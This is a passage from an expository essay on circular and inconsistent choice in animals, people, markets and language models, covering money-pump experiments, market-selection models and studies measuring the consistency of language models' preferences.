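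Both models require that the current menu help predict which options will persist or return. In most laboratory tests, the menu doesn't help predict this. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that animals may still respond as if it did, because their decision rules evolved where it usually does. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, make the general point that several rules may work well where they evolved but perform very differently in a laboratory. There, an animal could actually lose food by choosing in a circle, even though the rule that led it to do so had served its ancestors well.

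A biologist could explain almost any mistake by inventing a past environment in which it was useful, so *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* asks for quantitative models and evidence to support such explanations. *Irrational choice and the value of information* defends the search for them, arguing that animals' departures from a model's predictions can help researchers build a better model. Fawcett and colleagues propose testing the prediction that these biases should be stronger in species that depend on short-lived, clumped food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazing animals with a steady supply. Until researchers make such comparisons, the models show that circular choices can be worthwhile, but not that bees or jays make them for that reason.

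### Risks that everyone shares

Selection can also produce choices that depart from expected utility without being circular. The philosopher Samir Okasha discussed two strategies with the same average result but different risks. Suppose an animal of the cautious type always leaves five offspring, while one of the risky type leaves nine or one with equal probability.

If each risky animal has its own luck, good and bad results balance out across a large population, and both types multiply by five in each generation. But suppose the risky animals all depend on the same weather, so they do well or badly together. After one good year and one bad year, the risky type has multiplied by 9 × 1 = 9 and the cautious type by 5 × 5 = 25, so the cautious type will take over.

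A risky animal faces the same probabilities in both cases, so a utility function over its own number of offspring must value its gamble equally in both. Under selection, however, the gamble does as well as caution in one case and much worse in the other. A utility function can still fit if the outcome is the growth of the whole type in a given year and the utility is the logarithm of that growth. Selection then favours what looks like expected-utility maximisation for the lineage, but the individual animal need not be maximising the expected value of anything that happens to itself.

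### Competition inside the brain

An animal can't run in two directions at once, whatever it prefers. In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that vertebrates settle such conflicts in the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain. Output cells there fire constantly and inhibit the regions that control movement. The strength of the demand for each action works much like a bid. When one demand is strong enough, the basal ganglia release that action and keep inhibiting the competing ones.

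Recordings from monkeys fit this account, because some output cells pause just before an eye movement. The symptoms of Parkinson's disease also fit it. In that disease, the basal ganglia lose much of their dopamine and patients have difficulty starting to move. The basic circuit is very old, since lampreys have a similar one and their ancestors separated from ours about half a billion years ago.

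Selection has therefore kept a competitive mechanism for choosing actions, but this doesn't show that it has kept circular preferences. If every bid measured an action's total value on one scale, the highest bid would always belong to the best action. The sheltering robot goes in circles because each of its bids measures only what is at stake for one goal. A brain scan or recording that shows competition can't settle whether preferences are circular unless it also shows what the competing signals measure. The circuit's age doesn't prove that it is the best possible design either, because a mechanism that all movement depends on may be hard to replace.

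### The price of inconsistency in the wild

Few of these experiments measured how inconsistency affects an animal's lifetime number of offspring. Arbuthnott and colleagues linked choice to reproduction, but in a species that chose consistently. A recent capuchin study, *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, leaves to future research whether biases like those it observed occur in wild populations and how much they affect fitness.

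The loss from inconsistent choice may often be small. In the hummingbird experiment, a visit to the poorer of the two main flower types yielded energy 11% more slowly than a visit to the richer one. If a decoy shifted ten visits in every hundred from one type to the other, the average rate would change by only about 1%. The observed shift was towards the richer flower, so the inconsistency did no obvious harm. Selection can't remove a fault whose harm is too small to outweigh chance and the burden of a better mechanism. Fawcett and colleagues recognise negligible losses as a rival to their own explanation.

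Wild animals also rarely meet anything that could run a money pump. The closest equivalent may be a flowering plant, which offers nectar and gets its pollen carried in return. Shafir and co-workers have argued that the way pollinators compare flowers can influence how plants evolve to distribute nectar. A plant might gain by comparing well with its neighbours, but to run a money pump it would have to lead the same bee through a cycle of offers in the right order and gain from every round.

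## Inconsistent choice by people and in markets

A trader, unlike a flowering plant, can deliberately look for other people's mistakes and profit from them, so if exploitation removes inconsistent choice anywhere, it should do so in markets.

### Pumping people in the laboratory

The best-studied human inconsistency of this kind is the preference reversal. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets. The safe bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The risky bet gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Their expected values are almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people preferred to play the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one.

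Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, explain how a trader could exploit someone who would rather have a safe ticket than a risky one, but prices the safe ticket at $3 and the risky ticket at $5. The trader sells them the risky ticket for $5, swaps it for the safe ticket and buys the safe ticket back for $3. This leaves them with no ticket and $2 less. Their preferences form a circle once money is included, because they prefer the safe ticket to the risky one, consider the risky one as good as $5, prefer $5 to $3, and consider $3 as good as the safe ticket.

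Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made such trades with people who had reversed their preferences. According to Arkes and colleagues, reversals fell from 39 to 5 in groups exploited for at most two rounds, and from 55 to 1 after three rounds in a group with no limit.

Three other experiments made people pay for their reversals. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), a third of choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of exploitation and was below 5% after nine. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that reversals disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of 54 participants. The exception is an experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in which exploitation cut the average loss from a reversal by 39% but did not make reversals rarer. Their participants seem to have brought their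 prices closer together, but not enough to remove their circular preferences.

Ordinary market experience reduces preference reversals less reliably than a money pump does. Cox and Grether (1996) found far fewer reversals after five rounds of an auction, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds with real money. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that markets eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, where people choose the risky bet but put a higher price on the safe one. None of these experiments included a trader who exploited the participants, so reversals did not obviously lose them money.

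### What a trader could have taken from shoppers

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) uses checkout records from four grocery stores in an American city to estimate losses outside the laboratory. The researchers divided the records, which cover 494 households from June 1991 to June 1993, into 26 four-week periods.

They looked for contradictions between a household's purchases in different periods. Suppose coffee costs $3 a pack and tea $2 in one month, and the prices swap in the next. A household buys six packs of coffee and four of tea in the first month, then four of coffee and six of tea in the second. It spends $26 each month, though the other basket would have cost only $24. Its choice in the first month therefore suggests that it prefers the first basket, but its choice in the second month suggests the opposite. A trader who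 bought each basket when it cost $24 and sold it to the household for $26 would make $4 in total, or 7.7% of the $52 the household spent.

The same calculation works for longer circles. If a household buys baskets x₁ to xₙ at prices p₁ to pₙ, the trader's profit is

p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Dividing this by the household's total spending on those baskets gives what Echenique and colleagues call the money pump index.

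The formula measures inconsistency only if the purchases contradict one another. If someone buys ten apples at $2 each in a good month and five at $1 each in a bad month, the formula gives a "profit" of $5, but the purchases are consistent because the buyer could not afford ten apples in the bad month. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) therefore separates two notions of the money pump, each corresponding to a different notion of utility maximisation.

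About 80% of the households (395 of 494) made choices in two periods that contradicted each other at least once. Checking circles of three or four periods found only one more household. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues point out that the average index is hard to compute for large data sets. With 26 periods, there are already about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles.

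The potential losses were small. A typical contradiction would have let a trader take about 6% of what the household spent, or $12.80 out of average monthly food spending of $213. Contradictions were rare, and households that had any averaged three among their 325 pairs of periods. If a trader had exploited all three and taken 6% of two months' spending each time, the household would have lost about $77 out of some $5,500 over two years, or 1.4%.

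Even these contradictions may not be real. Echenique and colleagues knew the shelf prices but not all the coupons that shoppers could have used. In their statistical test, price errors of the size that missing coupons could cause were enough to explain every contradiction. When they assumed errors a fifth as large, about 5% of the contradictions were too big to explain this way. But the test tends not to reject rationality, so the result doesn't show that the households were consistent. Finding no contradictions would not have shown much either, because when the researchers simulated 494 households that divided their money at random, only three or four contradicted themselves.

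A household that used one utility function for some purchases and another for the rest would resemble an agent whose choices are governed by different goals at different times. Echenique and colleagues show that even a tiny price change can then produce a contradiction, and that the trader's profit grows with the difference between what the household would buy under each function. They tested for such a change of taste by comparing ice cream with all other food. If people wanted ice cream for different reasons in summer, average losses should have been larger when comparing summer with winter than when comparing winter with spring. They were smaller, at 1.5% against 2.2%, so the test found no sign of a change in taste. Larger households, which have more people's tastes to reconcile, also had milder contradictions than small ones.

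### Little evidence of harm, and a link with wealth

Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for evidence that inconsistency harms people. In 107 articles on circular preferences and money pumps, they found no case of anyone being continually exploited through circular choices among three or more options. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related effects, only the four experiments with exploitation had checked whether reversals led to losses. None of 200 publications on one form of menu dependence showed that it led to losses. The researchers also asked roughly 1,000 specialists for examples and received ten studies, only one of which seemed worth a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets as if two things together were more likely than one of them alone. An earlier experiment had found the same with real money.

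In some studies, consistent people did no better, or did worse, than inconsistent ones. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave more than 800 people 72 problems and found that those who violated expected utility and consistency over time earned more on average. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about screening for prostate cancer. The logical consistency of a person's probability estimates did not correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

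However, very few of the articles that Arkes and colleagues found had looked for losses. They acknowledge that a lack of evidence for harm does not show that there is none, and that researchers may have found it difficult to publish studies that found no losses.

By contrast, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, found that people who choose more consistently are wealthier. They gave 25 decisions to each of 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel. In each decision, the participant divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to be drawn. Points usually cost less in one account than in the other, and the prices changed every time. At the end, the computer picked one decision at random and paid €0.25 for each point earned in it.

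The researchers calculated how much they would have to shrink all of a person's budgets to remove the contradictions, and used the fraction that remained as the person's score. In the coffee and tea example, each basket cost $26 and the alternative cost $24, so the contradiction disappears once the budgets shrink by slightly more than 7.7%, and the household scores about 0.92. The Dutch participants averaged 0.88. High-income people scored 3.3 percentage points higher than low-income people, and young people scored 5.1 points higher than old people.

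The researchers compared scores with wealth in 517 households, using the score of the person who handled each household's finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more household wealth on average, after adjustment for income, education, occupation and family structure. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if there were no real relationship. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers also adjusted for earlier income, attitude to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live.

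This result is compatible with the findings of Arkes and colleagues, who asked whether breaking a rule of consistency leads to a loss. Choi and colleagues found that people who break such a rule more often in one task tend to own less. Both findings can be true if the task measures a general ability to make decisions carefully, which helps people in many situations where nobody is exploiting their inconsistent choices.

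The size of the losses supports this explanation. For the average household in the Dutch data, which had €164,130, an extra 18% is about €30,000. The grocery contradictions could have cost an American household at most about $39 a year, and losing €30,000 at that rate would take centuries. Choi and colleagues instead found differences in how people invested. The more consistent ones kept less of their wealth in checking and savings accounts, and a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency went with a 4.7-percentage-point higher chance of owning a home. Dutch tax rules strongly favour homes with a mortgage, and someone who rents all their life misses this advantage even if their choices never contradict each other.

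The correlation does not show what causes what. Wealthy people may have had better schools or more practice with money, and either could make them more consistent. The researchers could only partly adjust for intelligence, because they had scores on just a three-question reasoning test, and only for some participants. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and including the test somewhat reduced the estimated link between consistency and wealth. The study did not test whether teaching people to choose more consistently makes them richer.

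The study also provides little evidence about expected utility, since a perfect score requires only that some utility function fits the choices. Someone who puts every point in the first account scores 1, even when the second account is cheaper and just as likely to pay out. Choi and colleagues calculated a second score that penalises this mistake, which averaged 0.73. The second score did not help predict a person's wealth once they had accounted for the first.

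### Which traders keep their money

Wealth can also determine who remains in the market. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that economists could predict how firms behave without assuming that their managers know how to maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. If only one road has petrol stations, an observer will soon find travellers only on that road. Similarly, firms that happen to make profits survive, and others copy them. Three years later Milton Friedman used this reasoning to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that, whatever drives their decisions, firms that do not act as if they were maximising profit will lose money and eventually disappear unless someone keeps adding funds.

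Under this argument, a firm can survive with any internal organisation, even a committee that never agrees, as long as its actions are profitable. Firms also compete only with their actual rivals, so if no firm in an industry has found the most profitable method, the most profitable of the existing firms will survive. And because selection is by profit, a firm that perfectly serves its owners' aims can still disappear if they care about something else.

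The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley made the argument precise in 1992 for traders in a financial market. A simple example shows the main result. A coin comes up heads 60% of the time. Before each toss, a large market sells two kinds of ticket at 50 cents, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails. Traders spend all their money on tickets every time. A trader who puts a share *a* of their wealth on heads multiplies it by 2*a* if heads comes up and by 2(1 − *a*) otherwise. Over many tosses their wealth grows at an average rate of

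0.6 ln(2a) + 0.4 ln(2(1 − a))

per toss. This is highest when *a* is 0.6, so the trader who grows fastest divides their money in proportion to the true probabilities.

Suppose Ann and Bob bet on coin tosses, and each divides their money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Ann knows that the chance of heads is 60%, while Bob thinks it is 50%. Bob's wealth never changes, while Ann's grows at about 2% per toss. If they start with equal amounts, Ann, the better forecaster, will typically have 99 times as much as Bob after about 230 tosses.

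Carl also knows the true chance, but he wants the highest possible expected wealth. A heads ticket is worth 60 cents on average and sells for 50, so he spends all his money on heads at every toss. After ten tosses his expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times what he started with, compared with 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.5 times, under Ann's rule. But he has any money left only if all ten tosses come up heads, a 0.6% chance. Carl knows the true chance and maximises expected utility, yet in a market of many Anns and Carls, almost all the Carls soon have nothing.

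A mistaken belief can even help a trader survive. Dora and Ed are both more cautious than Ann, and each values a wealth of *W* at −1/*W*². Dora knows that heads has a 60% chance, but she is cautious enough to put only 53% of her money on heads. Ed thinks the chance is 77%, so he puts 60% of his money on heads. His wealth therefore grows as fast as Ann's, at 2% per toss, while Dora's grows at 1.1%. If Ed learned the truth, he would switch to Dora's bets because they serve his goals better, and his wealth would grow more slowly.

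Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that this depends on how much traders save. In the example, everyone reinvests everything. If traders instead choose how much to spend and save, and can trade on every possible event, then among equally patient traders the accurate forecasters end up with all the wealth, whatever their attitude to risk. Blume and Easley confirmed this in 2006 and worked out how accuracy trades off against patience. Suppose one trader knows the true chance of heads and values each period's spending at 95% of the previous period's, while another believes the chance is 50% and values each period's spending at 98% of the previous period's. The ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's then tends to grow by about 1% per toss. The accurate trader loses out because they prefer to spend sooner, which is a legitimate preference. Blume and Easley also showed that Sandroni's result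 can fail when traders cannot trade on every event.

Every trader in Sandroni's model and in Blume and Easley's later one already maximises expected utility, so these models can show which maximisers survive but not that maximisers displace other kinds of agent. Blume and Easley's 1992 model is more general because a trader's growth depends only on how they divide their money, whatever process produced the division. A winner-take-all agent could do very badly in this model. Suppose it has two goals, one that pays off on heads and one that pays off on tails, and each goal's proposal is to bet everything on its own outcome. Neither proposal is the compromise of dividing the money, so whichever wins the bidding, the agent loses everything the first time the coin lands the other way, which will be within a few tosses. If the agent had a third goal whose proposal was a 60–40 division, and that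 proposal usually won the bidding, it could survive as well as Ann.

### When exploiters compete

Having more traders who try to exploit inconsistent people could put those people at greater risk, but it could also protect them, because the traders have to compete with one another. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life. They would pay $10 million for one, but in a competitive market they can buy it at the ordinary price. If they believe that only apples from one farm will save them, that farmer can charge them far more.

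His main example is a consumer who has food for three days. She values each day's food by the logarithm of the amount, and on any day she gives each later day half the weight of the current one. On the first day, she gives the second and third days equal weight, so she would like to eat the same amount on both. On the second day, she gives that day twice the weight of the third. She does not foresee this change. In effect, she has three selves who take turns in control, and each decides alone during its turn.

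A single trader can exploit her. He first offers to even out the second and third days in exchange for some of her food, and the next day offers to undo the change for a further share. If two or more traders compete, they have to offer her fair prices, so she makes two pointless trades but ends up where she began:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food at the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
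| After trading with a single trader | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| After trading with competing traders | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that, in a competitive market, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. The result holds for a wide class of preferences and for any beliefs that consumers have about their own future behaviour. In an earlier version with the same title, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs can bring the losses back, but only for people who wrongly predict what they will do later. The energy that the sheltering robot uses to move between sites is such a transaction cost, and competition among traders would not return it.

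Economists have used money pumps to argue that inconsistent people must be rare or unimportant, either because they would go bankrupt or because we seldom see anyone trade themselves into poverty. Competition weakens both arguments. An inconsistent consumer in a competitive market keeps her money, so she does not go bankrupt, and she makes no ruinous trades for us to see. In the formula s = pL − c from the model of selection, competition reduces the loss *L* towards zero, which removes most of the pressure to become consistent.

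The same market can leave all three of the consumer's selves worse off. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for the three days. On the first day she trades for more food that day, and on the second she moves food from the third day to the second. She ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody has exploited her. But the value of her plan has fallen from 1.47 to 1.45 by the first day's standard, and it has fallen further by the standards of the second and third days. Foreseeing the problem does not help her, because she cannot stop her later self from trading without a binding contract that no third party could help her undo. Winner-take-all agents suffer the same loss when they pass over a compromise, and competition among traders does not prevent it.

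Competition also fails to protect people from costs they overlook. Laibson describes banks that offer cheap accounts and make their money from fees that some customers do not expect. Suppose an account costs the bank $100 to run, half the customers pay $80 in unexpected fees, and the rest avoid the fees with effort worth $10. Competition pushes the price of the account down to $60, where the bank breaks even. The careless customers then pay $140, while the careful ones pay the equivalent of $70. A rival that charges $100 with no hidden fees and explains the first bank's fees to everyone attracts nobody, because customers who understand the fees do better by staying with the first bank and avoiding them. No bank therefore gains by teaching careless customers about the fees, even though each of them would be $70 better off.

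More competition does not necessarily lower prices much when customers make random mistakes in judging products. In a model Laibson presents, where these mistakes follow a bell curve, sellers keep about a third of their original mark-up when the number of competing firms rises from ten to a million.

A well-behaved economy is therefore poor evidence that the people in it are consistent. Laibson gives an example in which some people plan their retirement rationally, some accept whatever savings rate their employer sets and some spend everything they earn. If the government sets the pension tax well and employers choose good default savings rates, average spending doesn't drop at retirement, whatever the share of each type, just as it wouldn't if everyone planned perfectly. The good planning can come from institutions, much as a designer could make a robot's behaviour look orderly by controlling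 its options.

### Learning to refuse a pump

The participants in Chu and Chu's experiment stopped losing money after a few rounds, but a person can stop such losses without becoming consistent in general. Someone who prices the safe ticket at $3 and the risky one at $5 can lower the second price, raise the first or refuse to trade with that experimenter. None of these changes affects how they choose between jobs, holidays or groceries. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson carried over to similar choices in which nobody exploited the participants, so people can learn something more general than a single refusal. But learning to match prices to choices among gambles is much less than acquiring one utility function for everything.

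The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued in 2001 that a money pump requires both circular preferences in single choices and an assumption about how those preferences govern a series of choices. One such assumption is that the person treats the third offer as if the first two had never happened. People who take their past trades into account, as under Thornley's rule, can escape a pump even if their preferences violate the usual axioms.

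An agent with competing goals lacks some advantages that these participants had. They lost money, which matters for almost everything a person wants, and they could remember each trade and see the total shrink. The sheltering robot records losses separately for each goal and does not compare its present position with the one three moves earlier. To learn as quickly as the participants did, it would need to remember its trades and have some way for a loss on all its goals to affect its next decision. It could then refuse the offer that completes a circle, as people did, without merging its goals.

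## Whether training makes language models' choices more consistent

The people in Chu and Chu's experiment learned to refuse a money pump by losing money to it. Companies train language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Neither stage is designed to stop a model from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If models nevertheless choose more consistently as they improve, training may be able to remove inconsistency even when nobody designed it to.

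Researchers do not know whether a language model contains anything like separate goals that compete for control, so measurements on language models do not test winner-take-all agents directly. A model does choose among competing options whenever it writes, but it scores possible next tokens (words or parts of words) rather than goals, and a higher score makes a token more likely to be written. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that these scores also put all the options in a prompt in a single order. A circle of preferences can therefore appear only across separate prompts, just as the sheltering robot's circle appears only when it chooses between two sites at a time.

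### Forced choices and fitted scores

To measure a model's preferences, researchers show it two options, labelled A and B, and make it pick one. They repeat this for many pairs and vary the order, because many models favour a particular position. Then they look for a score for each option that predicts the choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability of picking option *i*, listed first, over option *j* is

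1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ + b)),

where *s* is an option's score and *b* is the advantage of coming first. Without any position bias, an option whose score is 2 points higher wins 88% of the time.

Each option has only one score, so the fitted preferences can never form a cycle, even if the choices do. Suppose an agent ranks ten options consistently, except that it chooses the worst over the best. A single ranking still predicts 44 of its 45 pairwise choices, but 8 of the 120 sets of three options form cycles. Researchers therefore also count cycles in the original choices.

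Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported that larger and more capable models have more coherent preferences. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), that study asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. More capable models had stronger preferences and less often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But the choices were hypothetical, and people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they do when something is at stake.

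### Circles in twenty models

Wang and colleagues made each model carry out the task it chose. They use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, without assuming that models experience anything. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging in capability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real questions from Quora. In another, they chose between two work tasks from GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, and started on the one they picked. The researchers cut this work off after 300 tokens, but the models did not know this when they chose.

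Each model was given 900 pairs of questions. The more capable models were less likely to choose in circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and the logarithm of its rate of circular choices was −0.67, so capability accounts for about 45% of the variation in that logarithm between models.

Position bias complicates this result. A model that always picks the first option reveals no preference between the tasks, and if the order is random, its choices form circles a quarter of the time, as coin tosses would. Some models come close to this, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1 on the work tasks. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models for which position alone gave an option at least a 76% chance of being chosen. For the 14 models left in the question experiment,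 the correlation was −0.60, which is still statistically significant, although the rank correlation was not. For the 13 models left in the work experiment, it was only −0.25 (p = 0.42). With so few models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.35, so it doesn't show that the trend is absent.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because both position bias and a model's preferences can make its choices inconsistent. This makes sense if the concern is exploitation. A trader who controls the order of the options could get a strongly biased model to swap X for Y and then Y for X, charging a fee each time, without needing a third option. But position bias can hide how a model ranks the tasks, so the results without the biased models are better evidence of whether that ranking is consistent.

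Circles can also become rarer without any change in the ranking. Like the cichlids, a model with a consistent ranking can produce circles by mistake. A model that picks the higher-ranked option in each pair 75% of the time produces circles in about 19% of sets of three options, while one that does so 99% of the time produces them in only 1%. Wang and colleagues let the models choose with some randomness, and found that more capable models also had stronger preferences. Part of the decline in circles may reflect firmer choices between options that weaker models already ranked in the same order. To separate this from a real improvement in consistency, researchers would have to offer the same three pairs many times and check whether the majority choices still form a circle.

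More capable models were more likely than weaker ones to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, compared with a creative task of the same length. When free to choose, models write about a particular kind of subject, and nearly all of them preferred questions on it to every category of question that people had asked. Wang and colleagues find it hard to explain these preferences by what companies train models to do. So if training makes preferences more consistent, it may not do so by aligning them with the trainer's objective.

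### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A ranking of fixed options does not show how a model would treat a slightly different option. To test this, *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and added three worse and three better versions of each. For an endangered animal, the versions might range from extinction through stages of decline to full recovery. The researchers then had models compare all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, with the two options in reverse order half the time.

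The logic is the same as in the test for circles. If a model chooses the fourth rung of a ladder over some alternative, and prefers the fifth rung to the fourth, it should also choose the fifth rung over that alternative. Otherwise its preferences form a circle. Ajayi and colleagues therefore measured how often the model chose each rung over the same alternative. They counted its choices as consistent, or "strictly monotone", if the rate never fell from one rung to the next. With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, each model had 3,000 such tests.

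When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Their choices between rungs and other outcomes also generally followed the ladders, and the best-fitting line that never falls had an average R² of 0.932, where 1 is a perfect fit. But only 59.5% of the tests were strictly monotone, with individual models ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%.

These figures are compatible because a model fails the test if it picks any rung of the ladder less often than the one before. A ladder has six steps, and if each had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, all six would do so about 60% of the time. The test is also stricter than a test for circular preferences, so a 59.5% pass rate does not mean that the other 40.5% of tests contained them. For example, a model that picked one rung in all 20 comparisons and the next in 19 would fail, although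 it clearly preferred both rungs to the alternative.

The test can also be too lenient. A model that rejected every rung of a ladder would pass, because a rate that stays at zero never falls. Rejecting every rung may be reasonable if the alternative is much better than the top rung, but it could also mean the model isn't responding to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score for strict monotonicity, but its choices changed little from rung to rung, and it had the lowest share of tests with a statistically clear trend.

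Ajayi and colleagues found that consistency didn't rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the tests, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable model in Wang and colleagues' experiments, passed 60.0%, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 did even with reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, might make the small model more consistent, but they didn't test this.

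Allowing a model to reason before answering helped more. Six models took the test both ways:

| Model | Strictly monotone, without reasoning | Strictly monotone, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
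| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning improved strict monotonicity in five of the six models. But in all six it also reduced the share of tests with a clear trend, so part of the improvement may come from models responding less to differences between rungs.

Consistency also depended on the subject. With reasoning, the models passed 89% of the tests on average for life and species, but only 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learn from, since people argue about religion and freedom more than about whether species should survive. If so, imitating the training text better could preserve some inconsistencies, because many people with different values wrote it.

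The findings on scale need not contradict those of Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' experiments compared very different tasks, while neighbouring rungs of a ladder differ only slightly. A more capable model could have a clearer general ranking and still make mistakes when choosing between close options. The two studies also used different models, so we can learn little from either about the effect of making a model larger and changing nothing else.

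### Choosing between investments

Buchanan and Foster used much simpler options. They asked 12 models, none of which reasoned before answering, to choose between investments described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They could read the scores of the possible answers directly for seven of the models, and mostly estimated the probability of each answer from repeated answers for the rest.

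After the researchers corrected for position bias, every model preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk to one worse in both respects. Choices among three investments were also nearly always transitive. Of the 12 models, 11 chose A over C at least 95.7% of the time when they had chosen A over B and B over C, and four of those always did. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7% of the time. A model choosing at random would do so 50% of the time.

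A simple formula approximates these choices:

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation, and β measures dislike of risk. Suppose one investment returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, while another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. R is then 136 for the first and 1,044 for the second. The formula favours the riskier investment if β is below 6/908, or about 0.0066. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had a β of about 0.003, so by this formula it would take the riskier investment, while Ministral 3 8B, at about 0.011, would take the safer one. A model that uses such a formula can choose consistently among investments it has never seen, much like a network that stores one price for each kind of fruit. Religious freedom and human survival don't come with two numbers that a model can combine like this.

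Even here, the available options affected the models' choices. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than the original two in both return and risk. Under the principle they call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, this should not change the odds of choosing one original investment over the other. (This principle differs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of Independence, which concerns mixing lotteries.) On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122, where the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920, where they changed by a factor of about 1.2.

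The more likely choice usually stays the same when the odds change. If a model favours one investment by 100 to 1 and the third option divides those odds by 15, the odds are still almost 7 to 1. But if they were 2 to 1, the same change would make the other investment the favourite. Buchanan and Foster find that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this matters mainly when the model is nearly indifferent. This menu dependence is not a sign of competing goals. With Humphrys's learnt bids, an option that is worse for every goal would receive no bids and so have no effect.

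The researchers also showed that training can change a targeted preference. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk, one nearly indifferent (β = 0.0001) and one more cautious (β = 0.0045), and the model's choices then closely matched the targets. A developer can therefore train a model towards a chosen utility function over a narrow set of options. This is closer to design than to selection, because the developer specified the utility function beforehand.

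### When a model gives different answers

A model can also be inconsistent by giving different answers to the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

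This quantity does not measure whether preferences are circular. The sheltering robot has circular preferences, but its choices have no variance because it always chooses the same site from a given pair. Choices can also vary without circular preferences, as when an agent tosses a coin between two equally good options.

The measure can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right with probability *p*. With squared error, the total error is 2(1 − p), the squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and the variance is 2p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is *p*. A model that is right 20% of the time scores 0.2 and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9, although the second gives the same answer more often. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic measure of error, but they report similar patterns with squared error. They also point out that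 a model can make fewer errors and still have a higher error-incoherence.

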